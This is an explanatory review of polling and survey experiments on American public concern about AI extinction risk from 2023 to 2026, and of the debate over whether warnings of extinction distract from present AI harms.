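The write-ups contain some mistakes. Before seeing anything, 6.9% of Americans in the December study and 12.3% in the April study named AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the second figure is 178% of the first, so the increase is 78%. The shares amount to roughly 24 and 43 people out of 350, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. One of the two April posts also gives the number of participants as 300, but seven groups of 50 make 350.

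The Observatory campaigns on the subject it was measuring, so there is reason to treat its results with care. But it did publish the weak result for its own director's article.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied how warnings of extinction affect concern about present harms. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, based on an Oxford master's dissertation, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message had the largest effect on how serious the risk seemed, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on convincing people that regulation would work. On CNN in May, Hinton was credible and frightening, but he told Jake Tapper that he had no remedy to offer.

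### What people told pollsters

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in 2023, and by September the research group AI Impacts had found about 28 good surveys (*US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, 2023). The share of respondents who feared extinction from AI ranged from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because the questions differed.

Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 adults by telephone in late January, before any of the year's main interviews. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults one question about AI ending the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 people later that month. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the organisation's next survey, from 2–3 June. The magazine Reason covered a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May. *Growing public concern about the role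 of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,201 people recruited by random sampling of home addresses.

| Poll (2023) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence? | 55% very or somewhat |
| YouGov, 3 April | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
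| Observatory, April | Which three events could cause extinction? (no list) | 12% named AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Which of these is the likeliest cause of extinction? | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years, or 50? | 9% and 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | Could AI threaten the future of civilisation? | 61% yes |
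| Elsey and Moss, June | Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | 59% agreed |
| Pew, July–August | Are you more concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | 52% more concerned |

More people identified AI as a threat to humanity when a survey question mentioned it than when they had to think of it themselves. In April, 46% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending humanity when asked about it directly, but only 12% mentioned AI in response to an unprompted question. Britain had a similar gap. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name three likely causes of extinction, about 9% mentioned AI, whereas 17% had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people never think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when someone mentions it. Others may think of it but not say so for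 fear of looking silly.

Critics had complained that the first YouGov survey asked about machine intelligence and a pause before it asked about extinction, but those earlier questions don't fully explain the 46%. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens that changed the order, listed eight other threats alongside AI and let people call extinction by AI impossible, and 46% were again concerned. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, while two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and as many about world war. More people were concerned about certain specific ways for humanity to end than about humanity ending at all. That is logically backwards, but naming a threat makes it easier to imagine.

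Rethink Priorities objected to the word "concerned" because someone might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that it keeps them awake. So the organisation asked how much people worried day to day about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Someone can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" and still rarely think about the risk.

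How large people thought the risk was is even harder to establish. In June, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. AI Impacts cites another survey whose median was 1%, and argues that people's real estimate must be well under 15% because they rank several other dangers higher.

How a poll defines AI can affect the answers as much as the question does. Only 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm when Monmouth described it as computers "being able to think for themselves", compared with 48% when Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase. Polls also differ on which age group is more worried. Monmouth found that 61% of over-55s were worried about humanity's existence, compared with 46% of under-35s, while YouGov found people under 30 twice as likely as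 pensioners to be concerned.

Measured support for a pause depended heavily on the answers people could choose. YouGov tried a neutral wording, one that mentioned the letter's signatories and one that gave both sides, and found support of 57%, 61% and 60% respectively. The Observatory's participants could also answer "maybe", and only 24% said yes before seeing an item. Many of the people who backed a pause in YouGov's polling may have chosen "maybe" if it had been offered.

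AI regulation was popular before any executive asked the Senate for it. In a Fox News poll on 21–24 April, three weeks before Sam Altman testified, 76% of voters thought it important for the federal government to regulate AI, and 39% were confident that it could. A Monmouth poll in January found 55% in favour of a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines, and a Rethink Priorities poll in April found 70% in favour with a very similar question.

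People's fears about AI were often vague. When Fox News asked voters in late May for their main reaction to AI, without suggesting any answers, the most common response, from 16%, was that they were afraid or that it was dangerous, while 4% mentioned jobs. This resembles the unspecified "AI dangers" that spread through online news after ChatGPT's release. When the same poll asked directly, 56% said they were concerned about AI, which ranked eleventh among fifteen issues. Across the surveys that AI Impacts collected, the dangers that stood out most were false information and deepfakes, automation, and loss of privacy. Losing control of AI, which Hinton had emphasised on PBS and Yudkowsky on every podcast, stood out less.

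### Before and after the busiest month

If the interviews changed many minds, opinion should have shifted between late April and early June, when Hinton left Google and gave four interviews in eight days, Altman testified, and hundreds of experts and executives signed the statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities asked its question about daily worry before and after these events. In April, 71% worried a little at most, by the figure that Elsey and Moss use for comparison, and in June 68% did. They calculate that a person picked at random from the June survey would be more worried than one picked from the April survey about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

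YouGov's polling also found no increase in concern. On 20 November, after Hinton's appearance on *60 Minutes* and the summit at Bletchley Park, 43% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, slightly fewer than in April.

Pew, on the other hand, found a large rise in general unease. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, whereas one might expect a larger rise in the first group if media coverage were the cause. The comparison is imperfect, because the first group gained new members during the year, and someone who had heard only a little may have heard it from Hinton. Monmouth had similarly found in January that people who followed AI news closely were about as worried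 about AI's threat to human existence as those who didn't.

Later polls help show how unusual 2023 was. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks responses to its question through June 2026. Otto's group has also kept asking its unprompted question, and Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports YouGov's result from late 2024.

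| | Dec 2022 | Apr 2023 | Later in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | — | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | — | 46% | 43% | 36% | — | — |
| Observatory: names AI unprompted as a cause of extinction | 7% | 12% | — | 15% | 24% | 34% |

Pew's measure jumped in 2023 and has been stable since. YouGov's prompted measure fell between 2023 and late 2024 while the Observatory's unprompted one rose slightly, so the two can't simply be measuring the same thing. YouGov found concern rising again during 2025.

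In the Observatory's series, the first increase came before most of the famous television interviews. The figure rose by three points between April 2023 and April 2024, a period that included Hinton's 2023 interviews after he left Google, the extinction statement and the summit. With samples of about 300, that rise can't be distinguished from no change. The steeper rise came later, and the Observatory's author thinks faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI may have caused the jump in 2026.

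The 34% figure is also rough, as its author admits. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and the coders count "robots" and "computers" as AI. A reader of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the previous update, objected that a person may know the argument and still think three other disasters are more likely. The author agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference. If the reader is right, the series measures how readily AI comes to mind, which is still useful for understanding the effect of news coverage.

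Prompted questions still produce much higher figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

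In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, whatever Hinton's viewers on public television and Carlson's on Fox took from the interviews. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026, a political gap had opened, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned.

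### Interviews or ChatGPT?

The effect of the interviews can't be separated from the effect of ChatGPT in any of these trends. The chatbot caused much of the coverage, since producers booked Altman and Hinton because viewers had heard of it or tried it. In April, at least 80% of every group in the Observatory's study knew what ChatGPT was. Where worry rose in early 2023, people may have become worried by watching experts on television or, just as plausibly, by seeing ChatGPT write a decent essay.

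YouGov's April poll gives some support to the idea that using chatbots made people more worried about AI. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But frequent users may also be the people who seek out interviews about AI, and younger adults were more concerned than older ones, so the gap doesn't show that using a chatbot frightens people.

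Stable poll results are also hard to interpret. Elsey and Moss found almost no change between April and June. This may mean the interviews had little effect, but interest in a new product normally fades, so worry might have fallen without Hinton and the extinction statement. The interviews may also have strongly affected the few million people who saw them without noticeably changing the national average. If 9.7 million people watched Hinton on *60 Minutes* and a tenth of them became newly concerned, that would be under a million of the country's roughly 260 million adults, too few for any of these polls to detect.

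Researchers could test whether the interviews changed people's views by asking the same panel every few months what they had watched and what they thought. If a large poll happened to be under way on the Sunday Hinton appeared, they could also compare the people who answered on Saturday with those who answered on Monday. Nobody appears to have published either kind of analysis for the 2023 interviews.

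Some people who want stronger rules are pessimistic about what the warnings achieved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including the extinction statement, increased public interest in regulating AI. It suggests that talking to people directly about existential risk may not be a viable way to mobilise them. The polls are consistent with that, but support for regulation was already high in April 2023, so it had limited room to grow. The importance people gave to the issue stayed low.

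### An hour at Harvard

The closest evidence on longer conversations comes from a lecture-hall event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

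The event resembled a good podcast interview in some respects. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand, much as Dwarkesh Patel prepared for his conversation with Yudkowsky. One objection was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. Lex Fridman's best objection in 2023 was similar.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the smallest increase possible because the median could only move in whole ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the participants didn't change their answer.

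| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers changed most, and newcomers also became more confident in them. The self-described experts' answers either stayed the same or moved down, but 20% of that group is only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with the objections Kestin raised. If podcasts work similarly, a three-hour interview most influences the listeners who know least, who are also the least able to tell whether the host has missed something.

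The audience was not representative of the general public. They had come out on a weekday evening to hear about a book with that title, and only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject. Before Soares spoke, they put the risk at about 50% on average. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when they answered a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development.

As in the Observatory's studies, there was no control group or later survey. Although the poll was anonymous, participants may have given higher numbers out of politeness after an hour with the speaker. They also rated their earlier knowledge only at the end, when the talk could have changed their idea of how much they had known. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analysed how persuasive the talk had been.

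The mean estimate rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5%, after an hour at Harvard, and by 6.8 points, from 13.5%, after a single video or article in the Observatory's first study. Because the two groups started so far apart, the similarity of the increases may be a coincidence. The results do not support the idea that ten times as much talk changes people's estimates by ten times as much.

No published experiment appears to have tested a podcast interview about AI, and there is no public survey of who listened to Fridman's or Patel's episodes with Yudkowsky, how long they listened or what they thought afterwards. People paid to listen to three and a half hours of conversation for an experiment would be a different sort of audience from those who chose to. A more realistic test would give some volunteers a ten-minute clip, since many people come across these shows through clips, and give others a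 week to hear the whole episode.

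## Did talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

When Geoff Bennett interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on PBS in May 2023, he raised the complaint that warnings of a machine takeover draw attention away from fraud and discrimination. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Some of its supporters expected audiences to worry less about present harms, some expected journalists to cover them less, and others expected lawmakers to do less about them.

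Talk of extinction could have reduced concern about present harms among audiences, newsrooms or lawmakers without doing so in all three groups. For example, people might worry about biased hiring software as much as before while senators spend a hearing on licences for AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers have tested the effect on audiences in large experiments, but the evidence on newsrooms and lawmakers is indirect.

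### What the critics said

Hinton's interviews drew quick replies. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in mid-May that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and turn to today's problems. Meredith Whittaker told *Fast Company* that talk of conscious machines was distracting people from the handful of corporations that control the technology and decide whom it serves. She also disputed Hinton's use of "existential", saying that present harms weren't existential to a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups.

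Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres. But they suspected most signatories thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance, and in that case, they argued, harms already happening should come first. They wanted extinction to be discussed without dominating the conversation.

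That is an argument about priorities, and it could be right even if nobody was distracted. Other critics made causal claims. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) says that misinformation, privacy hazards and the displacement of creative work look inconsequential next to doomsday, which is a claim about audiences. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues made a causal claim about newsrooms, although they were worried about excessive regulation rather than neglected victims.

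The most common claim was that talk of extinction distracted lawmakers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was "harmful to those real pragmatic policy efforts". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of Timnit Gebru's research institute accused company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June editorial in *Nature* excerpted by the AI Now Institute, made two other objections. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets company executives dominate the discussion.

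Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave the fullest account of how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so attention tends to concentrate on one subject. Richards and colleagues compared AI extinction with an asteroid strike, a known danger on which societies spend little because other problems are more pressing.

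Limited attention doesn't prove that talk of extinction reduced concern about present harms, however, because an hour spent on extinction might replace an hour on football rather than an hour on deepfakes. Richards and colleagues have a stronger point about the content of rules. Limits on the open release of models might help prevent a runaway system, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. In that case, lawmakers would face a trade-off even if they had unlimited time.

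### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, the website that the Existential Risk Observatory had used for its much smaller studies, and nobody took part twice.

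Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines each, with their opening lines: one group read about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

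Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. One question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. The researchers came to suspect that people were confusing probability with seriousness, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three measures, which the paper calls capability, likelihood and impact.

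The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the 69 hypotheses the researchers tested across the three studies. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
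| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Only one of the seven changes, a rise in Study 1, was statistically significant after correction. Reading about extinction may have made AI seem more dangerous in general.

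The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the threshold. Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise instead, and its figures imply that any true drop was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Unlike in Study 3, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind rather than all of them. The paper's title states flatly that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but the results section reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do.

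In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about the same. People probably don't use such scales literally, since it would be strange to think a global catastrophe is no worse than biased software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

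### Why an interview might work differently

When Jake Tapper asked Hinton about Gebru on CNN, Hinton ranked her concerns below his own. Viewers who trust him might have become less concerned about present harms as a result. The headline experiments can't show whether this happened, because headlines about extinction don't normally tell readers that bias matters less. Researchers could test it by showing one group the full interview and another group the same interview without the exchange about Gebru.

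Participants also read for a few minutes and answered immediately, whereas the distraction hypothesis is mainly about months of repeated coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through the open letters and the main interviews, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen a lot of coverage.

On a rating scale, people can also give both extinction and job losses a nine out of ten, but they may write to a senator about only one. A test of limited attention would make people choose, for example by asking them to divide a sum of money between the two problems.

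### Newsrooms

Existential risk made up a small share of the AI harms the press reported, and total AI coverage grew several times over after ChatGPT's release, so stories about present harms could increase alongside stories about extinction. But we can't tell from those counts what editors would have published if Hinton had stayed at Google.

It is easier to see talk of extinction displacing talk of present harms within a single broadcast, because its length is fixed. The transcript of Tapper's interview with Hinton (CNN, 2023) contains very little about present harms. Hinton mentions people using AI to manipulate elections and fight wars with robots, but only to say that countries will find it harder to agree on those problems than on a takeover, which threatens them all. Tapper also plays a short clip of Steve Wozniak warning of "really evil purposes". An interview with a researcher on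 discrimination in the same slot would have been very different.

But the warnings also gave reporters a reason to call people who worked on present harms. O'Brien's article on Hinton's resignation quotes Margaret Mitchell, and *Fast Company* interviewed Whittaker that week because of what Hinton had said. Both women reached readers who might not otherwise have heard of them, though they were responding to Hinton's story. Whittaker complained that the people who had raised concerns earliest, particularly Black women and other women of colour, seemed easy to ignore until "the father" spoke.

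If extinction stories had been crowding out other subjects, present harms should have received more attention as those stories faded. The podcast introduction *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes how people "moved on" after 2023 and began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Stories about chatbots and suicide drew great public interest in 2025. But many more people were using chatbots by then and there were new deaths to report, so this interest doesn't show that talk of extinction had been holding back concern about present harms.

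### Lawmakers and funders

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into the claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. They tested each claim by asking whether the effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

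Uuk and his coauthors found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that and for much of the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

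People who doubt that talk of extinction distracted lawmakers from present harms have their best evidence in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which concerned catastrophic risks from the largest models. If lawmakers had been distracted, one would expect the reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after the extinction statement, also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement.

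These examples show that governments could act on present harms while people were talking about extinction, but they don't show that governments did as much as they otherwise would have. Legislators spent months on the vetoed bill, and we can't know what they would have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there are some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, which may do little against a system that escapes control.

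The strongest example for the critics is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division is reasonable if those bodies do the work. A House of Lords committee later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee pointed to cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, so at least some legislators agreed with the critics.

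Foundations don't seem to have stopped funding work on present harms either. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations often plan grants long in advance, and these figures don't show what shares of all AI funding went to work on present harms and on extinction risk.

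Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2023 that extinction shouldn't dominate the conversation. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction distracted from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim was wrong about public policy as well as individual opinion, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

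Others still hold the view. Bender told the BBC in 2026 that companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). This claim is about companies' intentions, and companies could try to distract people without succeeding. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as contested. It judges that the Zurich experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

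### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Some people who take extinction seriously object to talking about it for a different reason. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* was written by four people who say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but who now think the same warnings leave most of the public unmoved. They want a popular movement for AI regulation and don't think fear of extinction will create one.

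Part of the evidence is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Search data is a crude measure, because people can support regulation without searching for it. Many Americans already wanted AI regulation in early 2023, when almost no one was searching for the term.

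The researchers also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

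This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that even the top-ranked ones would get anyone to sign a petition. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme. The mental health score was low largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

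The paper suggests that warnings of extinction might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Nuclear war is a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion about it. The researchers reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

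Their findings fit the Zurich experiments, in which people also took present harms more seriously. The Observatory's participants became more supportive of a pause after seeing a warning, but answering "yes" in a paid survey takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

The researchers therefore recommend campaigning on jobs and children first. They hope that public anger about a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against more dangerous systems. On this view, attention to present harms could be the best way to get protection against extinction, nearly the opposite of what critics feared in 2023. But they concede that such a campaign might produce only age limits for chatbots, which would do little about biased hiring software or a machine takeover.
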